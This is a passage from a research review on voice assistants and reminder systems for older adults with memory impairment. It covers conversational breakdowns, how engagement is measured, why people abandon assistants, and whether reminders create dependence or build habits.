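| Memory of earlier exchanges | 68% | A wife asked whether her husband had taken his morning medicines, and the speaker didn't know how to help |
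| Explanation | 43% | A man thought he had taken his pills and asked why the speaker was asking now; it repeated the question |
| Language | 39% | A man asked whether he had taken his heart pill that day, and the speaker told him to try again |
| Flow | 21% | A man said he would check with his wife, and the speaker offered to set a reminder |

The shares add up to 171% because many breakdowns had more than one label. The boundaries between labels are also a matter of judgement. The man asking about his heart pill and the wife asking about her husband's medicines wanted much the same thing, a record of what someone had taken, but the researchers used one as an example of a language problem and the other as an example of a memory problem. The safest reading is that people most often wanted information that MATCHA had no way of getting.

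Breakdowns were still common after the redesign. The first phase had only 84 exchanges, so even if all of them were breakdowns, at least 240 of the 760 exchanges in the second phase (32%) were too. The participants in the second phase were also the ones who had liked the assistant enough to stay.

People tried different repairs for different problems. When the wording seemed to be the problem, they shortened or simplified what they said, which one caregiver called learning to "speak google". Others became elaborately polite or sarcastic. When the speaker kept following its script, they repeated themselves or said they had finished talking. When it failed to keep track of something, they repeated what they had told it before, mentioned the pillbox or asked someone else in the house. When it couldn't justify a reminder, they asked for evidence. Many of these repairs failed because the script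 had no way to incorporate the new information. One caregiver asked to be reminded an hour later every day, but the later reminder came only on the first day.

The repairs took effort, much of it from the caregivers. One caregiver, whose words became the paper's title, said that talking to the speaker felt like "another thing I have to manage". She was part of the couple who had left after four weeks because of travel, so people who stopped using MATCHA may have had more trouble with it than the second-phase figures suggest. She also saw the missing memory as a matter of respect, because a speaker that remembered what she had said yesterday would have shown that the designers had thought about her. Other participants at least partly blamed themselves and thought they only needed to learn the right words.

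### A month of recordings from 15 homes

MATCHA's logs contained only what the smart speaker had transcribed. Mahmood, Wang and Huang built a recorder that started when an Amazon Echo Dot's blue light came on and stopped ten seconds after it went out. Their recordings therefore also included requests the Echo Dot had missed and remarks people made afterwards. They placed the devices for four weeks in 15 homes, where 19 people aged 66 to 94 lived, none of whom had reported memory problems.

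In the Echo study, 632 of 2,552 exchanges (25%) contained an error, and nearly all of these errors caused a breakdown. This rate isn't comparable to MATCHA's 38%. The Echo study counted clear mistakes during all kinds of use, including music and weather, while the MATCHA study counted unmet expectations in conversations about medicines with people who had mild cognitive impairment.

In most of the errors (406, or 64%), the smart speaker recognized the words correctly but misunderstood the request, couldn't carry it out or didn't respond at all. Speech recognition failures caused 154 errors and users caused 72, including 49 in which someone called Alexa "Alexis". More than half of the questions about health led to errors, compared with 29% of those about entertainment.

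Errors occurred in 88 of 251 exchanges about reminders, and in 69 of those the person was trying to stop a reminder that was already sounding. People said "Thank you" or "I got it", but the smart speaker required a command such as "Stop". The woman who said that she had taken her medicine tried twice, then said "Cancel medicine", and finally silenced the reminder with "Cancel the alert". Alexa could keep track of completed reminders, but the woman never found the wording to mark this one as completed.

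Each failed repair counts as another error, so the 632 errors amount to 346 separate problems when each chain of failed attempts is treated as one. People gave up on 108 of these without trying again. They tried again on the other 238, and the first retry solved 107. In the end they solved 160 of the 346 problems (46%).

Alexa began the repair itself after only 29 of the 632 errors, for instance by asking for a missing detail. These repairs succeeded more often than the users' own, and Mahmood, Wang and Huang recommend that assistants make more of them. The comparison favours Alexa, however, because in 17 of the 29 cases the person had not finished the request, which is easier to put right than a misunderstanding. The recommendation still makes sense, because people reacted to about 80% of the breakdowns by saying "no", interrupting or trying again, and an assistant could use those reactions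 as a sign that its last reply was wrong.

Practice didn't help much. The error rate was 27% in the first and third weeks and 22% in the second and fourth, and people got no better at repairs. Even in this short time, they learned which phrases failed, but they had more trouble finding ones that worked because the reply "Sorry, I don't know that" didn't suggest what to say instead.

### What changes with a language model

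At the start of the third week, the researchers added ChatGPT 3.5, a version now outdated, to the speakers. It was a skill, an add-on program that the user opens with a phrase such as "Alexa, let's chat". People in only four of the 15 homes tried it, mostly around the day it was added. A man who didn't try it called skills "too complicated, too cumbersome" and found the idea of talking to a machine repugnant.

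The skill went wrong in 20 of 64 exchanges (31%), compared with 43% of the questions people asked ordinary Alexa. With so few exchanges, from people who had chosen to try it, the difference could easily be due to chance. The types of error are more informative. Most occurred because the smart speaker, not the model, misheard people, cut them off or stopped working. All five misunderstandings happened when someone was trying to leave the skill. One woman said "nothing else, thank you", but was offered more help and had to say "Alexa, stop". The model handled imperfect speech well, answering her question about why a dark bedroom helps with sleep even though the speaker had caught only part of it.

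The 2024 paper recommends language models to reduce breakdowns. In a later version, Mahmood, Wang and Huang are more cautious and stress that the models leave some difficulties unresolved and create new ones. The later home studies also suggest this, though they are small or unfinished.

Breakdowns over wording should largely disappear with LLM assistants. In an earlier deployment by Zubatiy and colleagues, someone told a scripted Google speaker that it was their 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas. It replied, "I don't know how to help with that". Any current LLM assistant would have suggestions. Language models can also make sense of requests that ramble or leave things out. *Helping the Helper* (Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues, 2026) collected older adults' questions about technology in a diary study and used a language model to rephrase them. Younger adults acting as helpers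 understood the rephrased questions better than the originals. This suggests that a model can work out what a long-winded question is about, though the study tested human helpers and not a home assistant.

Setting up reminders may become easier too. Users of the GPT-4 health assistant built by Mahmood and colleagues don't have to find the right command for a recurring alarm. When five older adults tried it at home, all of them set up their reminders, and they rated its usability 85 out of 100 on average. MATCHA's users gave that system almost the same score during the weeks when they ignored most of its prompts, so the rating is a poor guide to how well the GPT-4 assistant would work over several months.

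Turn-taking remains a problem. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes frustration with voice assistants that start talking before the person has finished, and treats this as a limitation even of assistants built on the latest language models. The paper isn't specifically about older adults, but someone who pauses to find a word is more likely to be cut off. The woman who used the ChatGPT skill most successfully still remarked, "I think I wasn't thinking fast enough."

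Conversations with newer assistants can last longer. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), older adults' sessions with a voice agent averaged 19 turns and six minutes. Their average ratings were between 3.2 and 3.4 for ease of use and between 3.6 and 3.9 for usefulness. Session length doesn't show whether the person was enjoying the conversation or struggling to repair it.

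A language model solves the memory problem only if it has the right record. To tell a wife whether her husband took his morning pills, an assistant needs data from a pillbox sensor or at least his earlier reply, and storing a "yes" doesn't make it more reliable. The assistant also has to interpret her question correctly. One of MATCHA's caregivers said that when she asked about her pillbox, she sometimes meant the morning's pills and sometimes what was left for the evening. Mathur and colleagues argue that an assistant that remembers everything but misjudges such questions could overwhelm people with irrelevant details. Their prediction is reasonable, though their data come from a scripted system.

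The study of Robin, the LLM assistant tested by Zubatiy and colleagues, is at an early stage, and so far the researchers have given examples of breakdowns but no rate. Some residents expect more than Robin can deliver. Because it can discuss books, it can also be criticized for discussing them superficially. A former English teacher who discussed her book with it said that it sounded like "a student who used SparkNotes", study guides that some students read instead of the book.

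The researchers also list made-up content among the new breakdowns, and this matters most when someone asks for an explanation. MATCHA's users sometimes responded to a reminder by asking if it was sure they hadn't already taken the pill. MATCHA couldn't answer, which was frustrating but left them to check the pillbox. An LLM assistant can give a fluent explanation even when it has no record of the dose.

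## Using, ignoring and giving up the assistant

Repeated breakdowns can make people stop using an assistant, but people also stop using assistants that work well. A tablet may show the weather faster, a spouse may dislike the speaker, or they may lose the internet connection it needs. Many never stop altogether and still ask the speaker for music now and then.

### Engagement, the task and the benefit

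Engagement, meaning how often someone responds to an assistant or starts an exchange, is easy to confuse with completing the task or benefiting from it. Suppose a tablet reminds a woman to drink a glass of water at eleven. Tapping Done is engagement, and drinking the water is the task. She could do both without any benefit, such as less dizziness in the afternoon or a son who stops worrying about her.

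Different measures of engagement can make the same people look like heavy or light users. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, a pilot study of about 100 people with no comparison group, reports usage over 214 days. Half of the participants used their smart speaker on at least 184 of those days, but the median was only about 2.4 exchanges a day, which could be asking for the weather in the morning and a song at night. Individual totals over the seven months ranged from 7 exchanges to 2,136.

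The programme also made automated calls to check on people's well-being. At six months, all 96 people still in the study answered, including those who rarely spoke to the speaker at other times. A month earlier, 90 of 97 had answered. The recorded reasons for the missed calls were mostly connection failures and failed identity checks, and only one person refused to talk. A lower response rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost interest.

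### Remindful: two homes, 1,123 reminders

Lai and Mihailidis tried Remindful, their system of preset messages on iPads, in two households. In one, a granddaughter looked after her grandfather in a house that several generations shared. In the other, a wife looked after her husband in a flat, with her brother helping from a distance.

| | Family house | Couple's flat |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the deployment | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
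| Screens for the person with dementia | 3 | 2 |
| Reminders delivered | 144 | 979 |
| Reminders acknowledged | 120 (83%) | 252 (26%) |
| Delivered per day | 5.1 | 17.5 |
| Acknowledged per day | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Both households answered four or five reminders a day, but the couple received more than three times as many. Their lower response rate may therefore not mean that the husband was less cooperative than the grandfather. A household may answer only a limited number of messages a day, in which case adding reminders lowers the rate without making anyone less willing. Two homes are too few to test this, and they differed in many other ways.

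Neither percentage measures how many tasks the men completed. In the family house, the grandfather sometimes tapped Done without doing the task. Lai and Mihailidis don't break the 120 acknowledgements down by button, so some may have been Do Later or Not Done. Other people in the house also noticed and acted on the reminders, and some of the taps may have been theirs.

In the flat, the log probably omitted more completed tasks than it wrongly included, because the couple were often out and the husband did some tasks after the message had expired. The entries his wife corrected are arguably the best evidence in the log, since they rest on what she saw, but they also mean that some of the 252 acknowledgements weren't his. Clock errors and a dead iPad may have added misses that neither man caused.

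Sometimes the husband disagreed with the reminder when it asked about a task he was sure he had done. He complained, "I'm telling you I did it and you said I didn't do it." It is unclear from the log whether he had forgotten or was right, since some tasks did go unrecorded.

The caregivers received alerts, a daily report of missed reminders and a weekly summary of how often, where and when someone had responded. The two who were monitoring remotely found the alerts most useful. The granddaughter, while at work, took a notification as a sign that her grandfather was "up and active". A tap on Done is fairly good evidence of that even if he hasn't taken the pill, provided he tapped it himself. The brother wanted alerts so that he could follow up.

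The wife used the reminders but rarely had time for the reports, although she was the person best placed to explain them. If the couple spent two afternoons at appointments, that week's percentage could fall without any change in her husband, so somebody had to note that they had been out. Her brother had the app on his phone but would not have known which reminders were missed on those afternoons. The caregivers suggested comparing longer periods and adding a quick way to mark absences. Both would help, but the wife, the busiest person in the household, would still have to mark the absences.

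Before building Remindful, Lai and Mihailidis interviewed ten caregivers, who wanted above all to verify that tasks were complete. The system gave the two families some reassurance and a reason to check, but it couldn't confirm that tasks were complete.

### Why one team stopped counting exchanges

Zubatiy and colleagues first measured use by counting exchanges, as most studies of smart speakers did. This count was the main result of their early deployments of scripted speakers, and they judged each deployment against the one before. The 26 pairs of older adults and caregivers produced 9,328 exchanges, or about five per household per day. The researchers also sorted the exchanges by complexity, from built-in functions such as the weather, through personal ones such as reminders, to add-on programs such as games.

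In the interviews, some people with high counts were unhappy because they had made the same request over and over. Someone who asks four times and gives up adds four exchanges to the total, while someone who gets the right answer the first time adds only one. Breakdowns had inflated MATCHA's count in the same way.

The definition of an exchange was also a problem because it included commands that took effect later, such as reminders. A daily alarm that nobody heard could apparently count as daily use. Caregivers did most of the setup of personal functions, so a household could have a high count even if the person with mild cognitive impairment never spoke to the speaker. The team read a high count as success for that person.

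The count of exchanges can be misleadingly low for the LLM assistant Robin, because its check-ins can succeed without a reply. Zubatiy and colleagues started the study with a dashboard that counted and sorted exchanges as before. They soon found they didn't know how to classify an unanswered check-in, or whether a five-minute chat was worth more or less than setting an alarm.

As a result, they now interview residents every week, whereas earlier studies held one interview at the end. They pay more attention to the number of turns in each conversation and less to how many conversations the resident starts, and they are considering measuring overall satisfaction. Their main recommendation is to give what participants say more weight than any count. In their experience, participants describe an assistant in terms of relief, companionship, trust and independence, and never mention how often they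 used it.

The case against counting exchanges is convincing, but the replacement measures also have weaknesses. Counting turns may have the same problem, since repairs also make a conversation longer. The number of turns also depends on the activity. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, memory and thinking exercises averaged 25 turns, compared with 19 across all sessions. Check-ins were generally shorter than sessions meant to provide help, but a check-in may be short because everything is fine. Satisfaction is no more reliable as a measure, since MATCHA received high ratings but had a low early response rate.

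Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to tell a researcher they like. *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (Mahmood and Huang, 2024) looks back on the month-long Echo study and the projects that followed it. Participants texted the researchers unprompted, asked for help with other technology long after the study had ended and offered to host a graduation party. People this friendly with a researcher may hold back criticism of the device she has brought them. They were less polite when they were recorded with no researcher present, and one called Alexa "a circular idiot". Weekly interviews also remind people that the assistant is there, which could increase the use that the researchers are trying to understand.

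Even so, the interviews are the only proposed measure that can distinguish a check-in that someone heard and found useful from one that played in an empty room. They are a sensible choice for Robin's residents, who live independently and can usually describe their week, but would work less well with people who can't remember whether the speaker played a check-in that morning. None of the proposed measures would show whether anyone took a pill.

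### Why people cut back or stop

The main causes of disengagement, a lasting fall in use, are having no need for the assistant, annoyance, device failure, illness or decline, and settling into contented occasional use. The right response depends on the cause. Someone whose tablet has stopped working needs a new one, someone who finds 17 reminders a day unbearable needs fewer, and someone who is happy using the speaker twice a week needs no help.

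*Alexa is a Toy* (Trajkova and Martin-Hammond, 2020), the best-known study of this question, dates from when smart speakers gave scripted replies. It reports on eight focus groups with 38 residents of an American retirement community spread over three sites. Thirty-six of them had joined a scheme that gave them an Amazon Echo and technical help, and had owned the device for at least a year. Of those 36, seven used it daily, 24 used it a little and five had stopped. The other two residents had never had one.

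Trajkova and Martin-Hammond conclude that most participants became non-users, but they follow a research tradition that counts limited use as a form of non-use. Only 5 of the 36 owners (14%) had stopped using the speaker altogether. The categories are also based on what people said in a group, and some called themselves non-users and then explained what they used the Echo for.

Most of these residents had little need for the Echo because they could already do what it did. They preferred a phone or an iPad for the weather because it showed several days at a glance. They often called the Echo a toy, meaning that it was pleasant to have but easy to do without. Some felt that asking a machine to do something they could do themselves would make them less independent. *Long-Term Adoption or Abandonment of Smart Technology*, an interview study of home care in China, similarly found that older people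 who had taken up a device on the advice of relatives or experts gave it up if it had no obvious advantage over the old way.

Whether someone needs a speaker depends on what else they have and what they can still do. One man in the American focus groups could no longer see the clock or read the community newsletter. He used his Echo every day to ask the time, hear the day's events and get a reminder ten or fifteen minutes before he had to leave. In *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use*, Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater gave speakers to seven people who rarely used computers. Some kinds of use fell within three weeks, but they valued being able to look things up with the speaker, which residents with iPads had found pointless.

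People find it easiest to learn to use an assistant before they need it, when they also have the least reason to use it. One resident joined the Echo scheme to learn how it worked before losing the ability to use a computer. A study that follows such people for a year will record low use and can't show whether the early practice helps them later.

**Annoyance.** For *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults*, Upadhyay, Heung and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten residents of an assisted living community who had used Alexa for at least a year. One woman had asked it about the community's schedule, and it then announced activities every 15 minutes. She said this "drove me nuts", so she cancelled the announcements and went back to the printed schedule. She kept using Alexa for other things, so researchers would have to track use of both the speaker and the schedule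 feature to see that she had given up only the feature.

The assistant may also annoy someone else in the home. In the American focus groups, one man's wife was worried about privacy and had the Echo moved from the bedroom to his study. A woman kept hers switched off whenever her husband was home. Another man had almost stopped using his because the voice frightened his wife, who had an anxiety disorder and was at home whenever he was.

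**Failure of the device.** A smart speaker doesn't work without an internet connection, which is often the weakest part. In *Using Smart Speaker Technology for Health and Well-being*, 28 of 39 older adults kept their speaker after the study. Three of the 11 who gave it up had relied on the study's internet connection and couldn't maintain one of their own. Others had trouble hearing the speaker or dealing with the internet provider. Only 9 of the 17 people who had no internet before the study kept both the speaker and the connection, compared with what appears to be 19 of the 22 who were already online. In the Chinese interviews, faults were harder to tolerate when a company linked several devices into one package, because a small defect in one affected the others.

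**Illness or decline.** Evidence on this cause is limited because people who become too ill to use the assistant tend to leave the study as well. SMART4MD's dropouts had worse memory scores at the start. But poor health can also increase use. One of the ten Alexa users had a fall early in the pandemic and had to rest for long stretches. She first began to like Alexa when she asked it to play Frank Sinatra.

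Good health can have the opposite effect. In *Exploring integration and use of voice assistants with older adults over time* (2026), Grigorovich, Harris and colleagues gave 20 people a Google smart display and training. Before it arrived, all of them expected it to be easy to use and helpful. A month later, some had used it less than planned because they were too busy or not at home. Participants averaged about six queries a day, mostly for music, reminders, timers and the weather. The published range and standard deviation for the month contradict each other, so only the average is quoted here.

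One resident among the 24 light users in the American focus groups asked the Echo for the weather every morning while getting ready and sometimes for quiet piano music. That person had little use for its other functions and apparently no complaints. Other light users were disappointed, including one who wanted features that worked "every time you ask it instead of once every six times" and called the Echo a waste. Trajkova and Martin-Hammond don't report how many light users were content and how many were disappointed.

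Most Echo owners in the retirement community still had their device after a year but hardly used it. This is a reason for caution about the review *Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults*, which treats people's wish to keep using their devices after a study as a sign of longer-term acceptability.

Teaching may keep people interested. All ten of the residents whom Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed used Alexa daily, and one used it 15 to 20 times a day. The company Soundmind had given demonstrations, and each week staff handed out a one-page flyer with new things to try, which some residents kept beside the device. After Mahmood and Huang's month-long study, one woman bought two more speakers and said she had learned what Alexa could do "because you kept feeding me things". People who had owned Echo devices before joining the research knew fewer functions and were less inclined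 to explore.

However, these ten residents can't show how often teaching works, because Upadhyay and colleagues recruited only people who had used Alexa for at least a year, which left out anyone who had given it up. They also held the interviews in late 2020, when pandemic rules confined residents to their rooms and left them few alternatives to the speaker. Participants in *Alexa is a Toy* had technical help too, but most of them gradually stopped using the Echo.

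Nobody has published comparable figures for people who have lived with an LLM assistant for a year or more. In the study of AI care assistants, people's stated intention to keep using the voice agent stayed between 3.7 and 3.8 throughout, but the Google display's users were just as hopeful before they found they were too busy to use it. A language model removes one common complaint, that Alexa required exact wording, but it doesn't help if a person's iPad already shows the week's weather or her husband doesn't want a microphone in the flat.

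### A daily user and a mostly silent household

People who use an assistant often may still not get what they need from it. One 76-year-old in assisted living had used Alexa for at least a year and relied on it to wake her up, play music, tell jokes and read out the menu. She was waiting to hear whether something removed from her back was cancerous, and wanted Alexa to remind her to call the doctor on the day the result was due. Alexa could do this, but she didn't know how to ask. At least two other residents wanted reminders and had never set one up.

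Her daily use was good evidence that she enjoyed the music and the jokes, which is a real benefit. But a count of her exchanges would not have shown that she was unable to use the function most important to her health. This emerged when she was asked what she wished Alexa could do. An LLM assistant should understand a request for that function in her own words, though she would still have to realise that she could make it.

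Low use does not always mean that an assistant has failed. The couple with Remindful left 727 of 979 reminders unanswered, but the wife found the system useful because "it's a reminder for me, not for him". When she heard a prompt, she checked whether her husband had done the task. If she then helped him do it and nobody touched the screen, the log recorded the reminder as missed even though it had worked.

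The case shows only that a system can be useful despite a low response rate, not that 26% is a good result. The reminders sometimes confused the woman's husband and made him feel that someone was forcing him, and she had to do the checking while ill herself. Nobody recorded how often she checked or what she found.

An assistant can have an effect even when nobody uses it. In *Investigating the Integration and the Long-Term Use of Smart Speakers*, one older adult explained that seeing the speaker was a reminder to take pills, and the study also describes keeping it beside the medicine box. Usage logs would not record this effect, though a sticky note might have worked as well. Frequency of use is also a poor measure of success for emergency functions. People in the rural programme used the "Help me" command three times, which would make it one of the least successful features by that measure.

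Low use sometimes does mean that an assistant has little value to its user. Many SMART4MD users seldom opened the app, and interviews suggested that they did not find its reminders useful. One Echo owner in the retirement community used the device so little that they gave it away.

The effect of ignoring an assistant depends on how the person manages without it. The woman who silenced Alexa's announcements had a printed schedule and lost nothing. The husband ignored the screens, but his wife heard them. The 727 unanswered reminders would have been far more worrying if he had lived alone, with nobody there to check.

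## Depending on the prompt: memory, habit and what happens when reminders stop

People who ignore an assistant lose little when it breaks, but those who act on every reminder may lose more because they may have stopped trying to remember for themselves. A person depends on prompts if they do worse without reminders than they did before the reminders began.

Dependence is easy to confuse with making good use of a memory aid. Suppose a woman takes 80% of her pills unaided, 95% with a speaker and 80% again when someone unplugs it. She relies on the speaker for the extra 15 points, but she does as well without it as she did before. She would be dependent if she fell to 60% once it was unplugged. The retirement community resident who could no longer see the clock asked his Echo for the time every day, but the Echo hadn't weakened his eyesight. Dependence also differs from over-reliance, which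 is acting on an assistant's output when it is wrong, because someone can depend on an assistant that is always right.

### A formula for dependence

Four quantities are enough to work out whether reminders help on balance:

- p0 is the chance that the person takes a dose before having any reminders.
- p1 is the chance with a prompt.
- p2 is the chance without a prompt, after weeks of prompting.
- r is the share of prompts that arrive.

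Expected adherence is then:

r × p1 + (1 − r) × p2

Take an invented case, a man on one pill a day with p0 = 0.80, p1 = 0.95 and p2 = 0.60. If 90% of the prompts arrive, he takes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5% of his pills, up from 80%. To find the point at which the reminders stop helping, set the formula equal to p0 and solve for r:

r = (p0 − p2) ÷ (p1 − p2) = 0.20 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.57

He is better off on average if more than four in seven prompts arrive, and a working device should easily deliver that many.

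A week-long outage looks worse. Before he had reminders, he missed an average of 1.4 pills a week (7 × 0.20). In a week without prompts, he now misses an average of 2.8 (7 × 0.40). If each day is independent of the others, his chance of missing at least three pills that week rises from 15% to 58%. Over a year with one such week, however, he misses about 21 pills, compared with 73 if he had never had reminders. Whether the extra missed pills that week matter more than the reduction over the year depends on the drug.

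The formula treats p2 as fixed, which it probably isn't. A man who knows his speaker is broken can stick a note on the fridge, but he has no reason to if it has lost its connection without his noticing. If his memory is getting worse, p0 should be the chance that he would take the pill today if he had never had reminders, which may be much lower than it was a year ago.

### Handing an intention to a reminder

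In psychology, prospective memory means remembering to do something later, and intention offloading means handing that job to a note, an alarm or a speaker. Dupre and Ball (2026) come close to measuring p0, p1 and p2 in a single experiment in *Let it go*. In the experiment, 320 students sorted strings of letters on a screen into words and non-words. Before each of two sessions, they also memorised four pairs of words, such as DUNE and MANOR. When the first word of a pair later appeared, they had to press the space bar and type the second.

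One group never had reminders. For everyone else, the pairs stayed at the top of the screen during the first session's test, so these students learned that the reminders worked. Before the second session, the researchers told some of them that the reminders would definitely appear again and others that there was a 50% chance. They then left the reminders out for about half of the students in each of these two groups.

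Students who were certain they would get a reminder, and did, responded correctly to 76% of the words. Those who were certain but didn't get one responded correctly to 15%, compared with 29% for students who had never had reminders. Before the test, the researchers had interrupted all the students from time to time to ask what they were thinking about. Students who were certain of a reminder were thinking about the word pairs about 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for those who had never had reminders.

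The evidence that these students thought less about the task is much stronger than the evidence that they forgot more. The fall from 29% to 15% is about half a word out of four. It is barely statistically significant (P=.045), and the data are less than three times more likely if there is a real difference than if there is none, which Dupre and Ball treat as equivocal. The students without reminders in the other half of the experiment did exactly the same task and scored 24%, so averages in this experiment evidently vary by several points.

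Peper and Ball (2025), in *Great Expectations*, trace poorer memory after reminders stop to the learning stage. Participants had reminders for the first three rounds of a word-learning task but not for the fourth. Before the fourth round, the researchers told some participants that there would be no reminder and others that there would be one. Those who expected a reminder put less effort into learning the words and remembered fewer of them. When the researchers made people process the words more deeply, the disadvantage disappeared.

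This limits how far the result applies to taking pills. The students had minutes to learn words they had no other reason to remember. A man who has taken a blood pressure pill for ten years knew what to do long before he had a smart speaker, and seeing the pillbox on the counter may also remind him. A new prescription is closer to the experiment, because if his daughter enters it in the app on the day he collects it, he may never learn the schedule. The experiment also suggests that people cope better with a gap in reminders if they know about it in advance.

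In *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of this research, Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2023) warn that people may remember only trivial things if their reminders fail, because they are more likely to set reminders for important ones. At home, someone might then water the plants but miss a heart pill. While the reminders work, the same habit helps people remember more of the small things they haven't set reminders for.

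Most of these experiments tested students, and older adults may be less inclined to depend on reminders. Gilbert and colleagues describe one study in which younger adults set more reminders than they needed, while older adults set about as many as they needed. In another, older adults overestimated how well they would do without help and didn't set enough reminders to make up for their weaker memory.

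*Reminders Eliminate Age-Related Declines in Prospective Memory* (Ball, Peper and Robison, 2024) reports an experiment in which 37 older adults, aged 67 on average, and 44 younger adults watched for examples of categories such as fruit or sport. With four categories to remember and no reminder, the older adults spotted fewer examples than the younger ones. With the categories displayed on the screen, they did as well as the younger group, and an eye tracker showed that they checked the display more often. In an easier version with particular words to watch for, the two groups did equally well even without reminders. Participants found out whether a round would have reminders only after they had learned its categories, so nobody could put less effort into learning because they knew a reminder was coming. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reminders help older adults, but not evidence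 about whether people come to depend on them.

### Whether reminders build a habit or get in its way

Weeks of prompting could also make someone better at managing alone. A habit is a learned link between a cue and an action, strong enough that the cue triggers the action with little thought. If a woman's reminders lead her to take her pill after breakfast every day, breakfast alone may eventually prompt her to take it. Her p2 would then be higher than her p0, and the reminders would have helped her even if they stopped permanently.

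In a four-week study, Stawarz, Cox and Blandford (2015, *Beyond self-tracking and reminders*) found that reminders helped people repeat a new behaviour but hindered it from becoming a habit. Using events as cues made the behaviour more automatic. Positive reinforcement had no effect, so MATCHA's cheers may not help either. Reminders probably hinder habits because people learn to respond to whatever comes just before the action. Someone who always takes a pill after a chime learns to take it when they hear the chime, which doesn't help once the chime stops.

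However, four weeks is a short time to judge whether a habit has formed. Keller and colleagues (2021) followed 192 adults for 84 days as they tried to make an everyday eating behaviour automatic. Those who succeeded took a median of 59 days. *Habit formation following routine-based versus time-based cue planning* also reports that linking the behaviour to a time of day worked about as well as linking it to a routine. This only partly contradicts Stawarz and colleagues, since planning to do something at noon is different from waiting for an alarm at noon.

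A reminder could name the routine as well as the time, for example "Now that you've had breakfast, take your blood pressure pill". Stawarz and colleagues recommend using reminders to reinforce such plans. In a slide presentation, Stawarz, Cox and Blandford reported that 44% of the 115 habit apps they reviewed had reminders, but only 3% helped users create a routine.

Renfree, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Don't Kick the Habit*, interviewed 16 users of a habit app called Lift, aged 18 to 54. All of them had stopped using it, temporarily or permanently, and several said that their exercise or other routines then lapsed. One man said that "it all kind of collapsed" when he was looking for a new job. Renfree and colleagues call this dependency, but it mostly doesn't meet the definition used here, because someone who did no press-ups before Lift and does none after it has returned to p0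 rather than fallen below it. The man's job search may also have ended both his routines and his use of the app.

Someone can fail to form a habit without becoming dependent on reminders. Gardner (2024) argues in *What is habit and how can it be used* that a habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a behaviour going. Many people presumably take a pill every day because they intend to, and would continue if their reminders stopped.

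### Home trials and the missing measurement

To measure dependence at home, researchers have to stop the reminders and keep counting doses. At least one home study of older adults with mild cognitive impairment has done this. In Zárate-Bravo and colleagues' study in Mexicali, the researchers took the parakeet display away after five weeks and went on counting pills. The averages before, during and after can stand in for p0, p1 and p2:

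| | p0 | p1 | p2 | Reminders help if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Dupre and Ball, students | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Zárate-Bravo and colleagues, display group | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.22 |

In both studies, the reminders would have helped on average even if most had failed to arrive. The Mexicali figures are too weak to establish dependence, because a fall to four points below the starting level among eight people could easily be due to chance, and pill counts above 100% had inflated some of the scores.

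A larger trial provides better evidence, and it points the other way. In *Short and long term effects of real time medication monitoring*, Vervloet and colleagues (2014) enrolled 161 people with type 2 diabetes who weren't taking their medicines regularly. For six months, 56 had an electronic dispenser and got a text message only if they missed a dose, 48 had the dispenser without the messages, and 57 had neither. The group with messages had higher adherence than the group with neither, and the research institute Nivel reports that the difference remained a year and a half after the messages stopped.

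That is the opposite of dependence, and it lasted long enough to be convincing within the study's limits. However, the participants had diabetes, not memory problems, and the study measured pharmacy refills rather than doses taken. The comparison group also had no dispenser, so some of the lasting benefit may have come from six months of monitoring instead of the messages.

The timing of the messages may also have mattered, because people had to try to remember each dose and got a message only after missing it. Most of the assistants in the home studies remind people before they have had a chance to remember, so they get no practice. Reminding people only about missed doses requires a dispenser or bottle that can detect them, but the extra equipment would be worth the money if this preserves people's own memory for the task. A cheaper option is to taper the reminders. In *Use of text messages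 to promote medication adherence and reduce blood pressure*, one group of patients with high blood pressure got dose reminders every day in the first month, every three days in the second, once a week in the third and none in the fourth.

Trials with people who have memory problems have mostly tested whether they can use a memory aid at all. In *Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning*, Scullin and colleagues (2022) gave 52 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, with an average age of 75, either a reminder app or a voice recorder app to use on a phone for four weeks. Participants completed about 52% of the tasks the researchers set, such as phoning the laboratory on certain days, and reported large improvements in everyday remembering. Those who used the apps more did better, and their care partners reported greater gains in independence.

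Everyone in the trial had an app, so the improvements may be partly due to training, attention or hope. People whose memory held up better may also have found it easier to keep using the app. The most interesting result for dependence is that the reminder app group did better in the first week and the voice recorder group did better in the fourth (P=.010). One possible explanation is that an ordinary recorder doesn't sound an alarm, so its users had to keep more of their plans in mind, but the trial didn't test this by taking the phones away. The University of Texas at Austin describes a follow-up trial with 200 people that will test how long the benefits last.

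A small laboratory study found another possible sign of offloading. In *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion*, Hackett, Lehman and colleagues (2020) tested a phone reminder app with ten people who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Participants completed more tasks and checked less when they used the app. When they worked without it, those who checked more completed more tasks. Checking less may simply have saved them effort, but if they also lost the habit of checking, they would be worse off on a day when the app failed.

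### VOICE-COG: 12 weeks with a programme on Alexa

The most recent trial of spoken prompts for people with memory problems is VOICE-COG. Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*, recruited 30 Australians aged 60 to 85 who said a clinician had recently diagnosed them with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Fifteen, chosen at random, received the programme for 12 weeks. The other 15 had their usual care and a weekly emailed factsheet about dementia.

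Each person in the programme group first met a psychologist on Zoom, with a care partner, and chose two or three goals. These included getting to appointments, taking medicines, drinking enough water, writing a life story and managing low mood. Researchers then entered a personal schedule of prompts, which an Amazon Echo Show 8 delivered as speech, pictures, text and video. The assistant was scripted, with its content fixed in advance. People had between 7 and 52 prompts a week.

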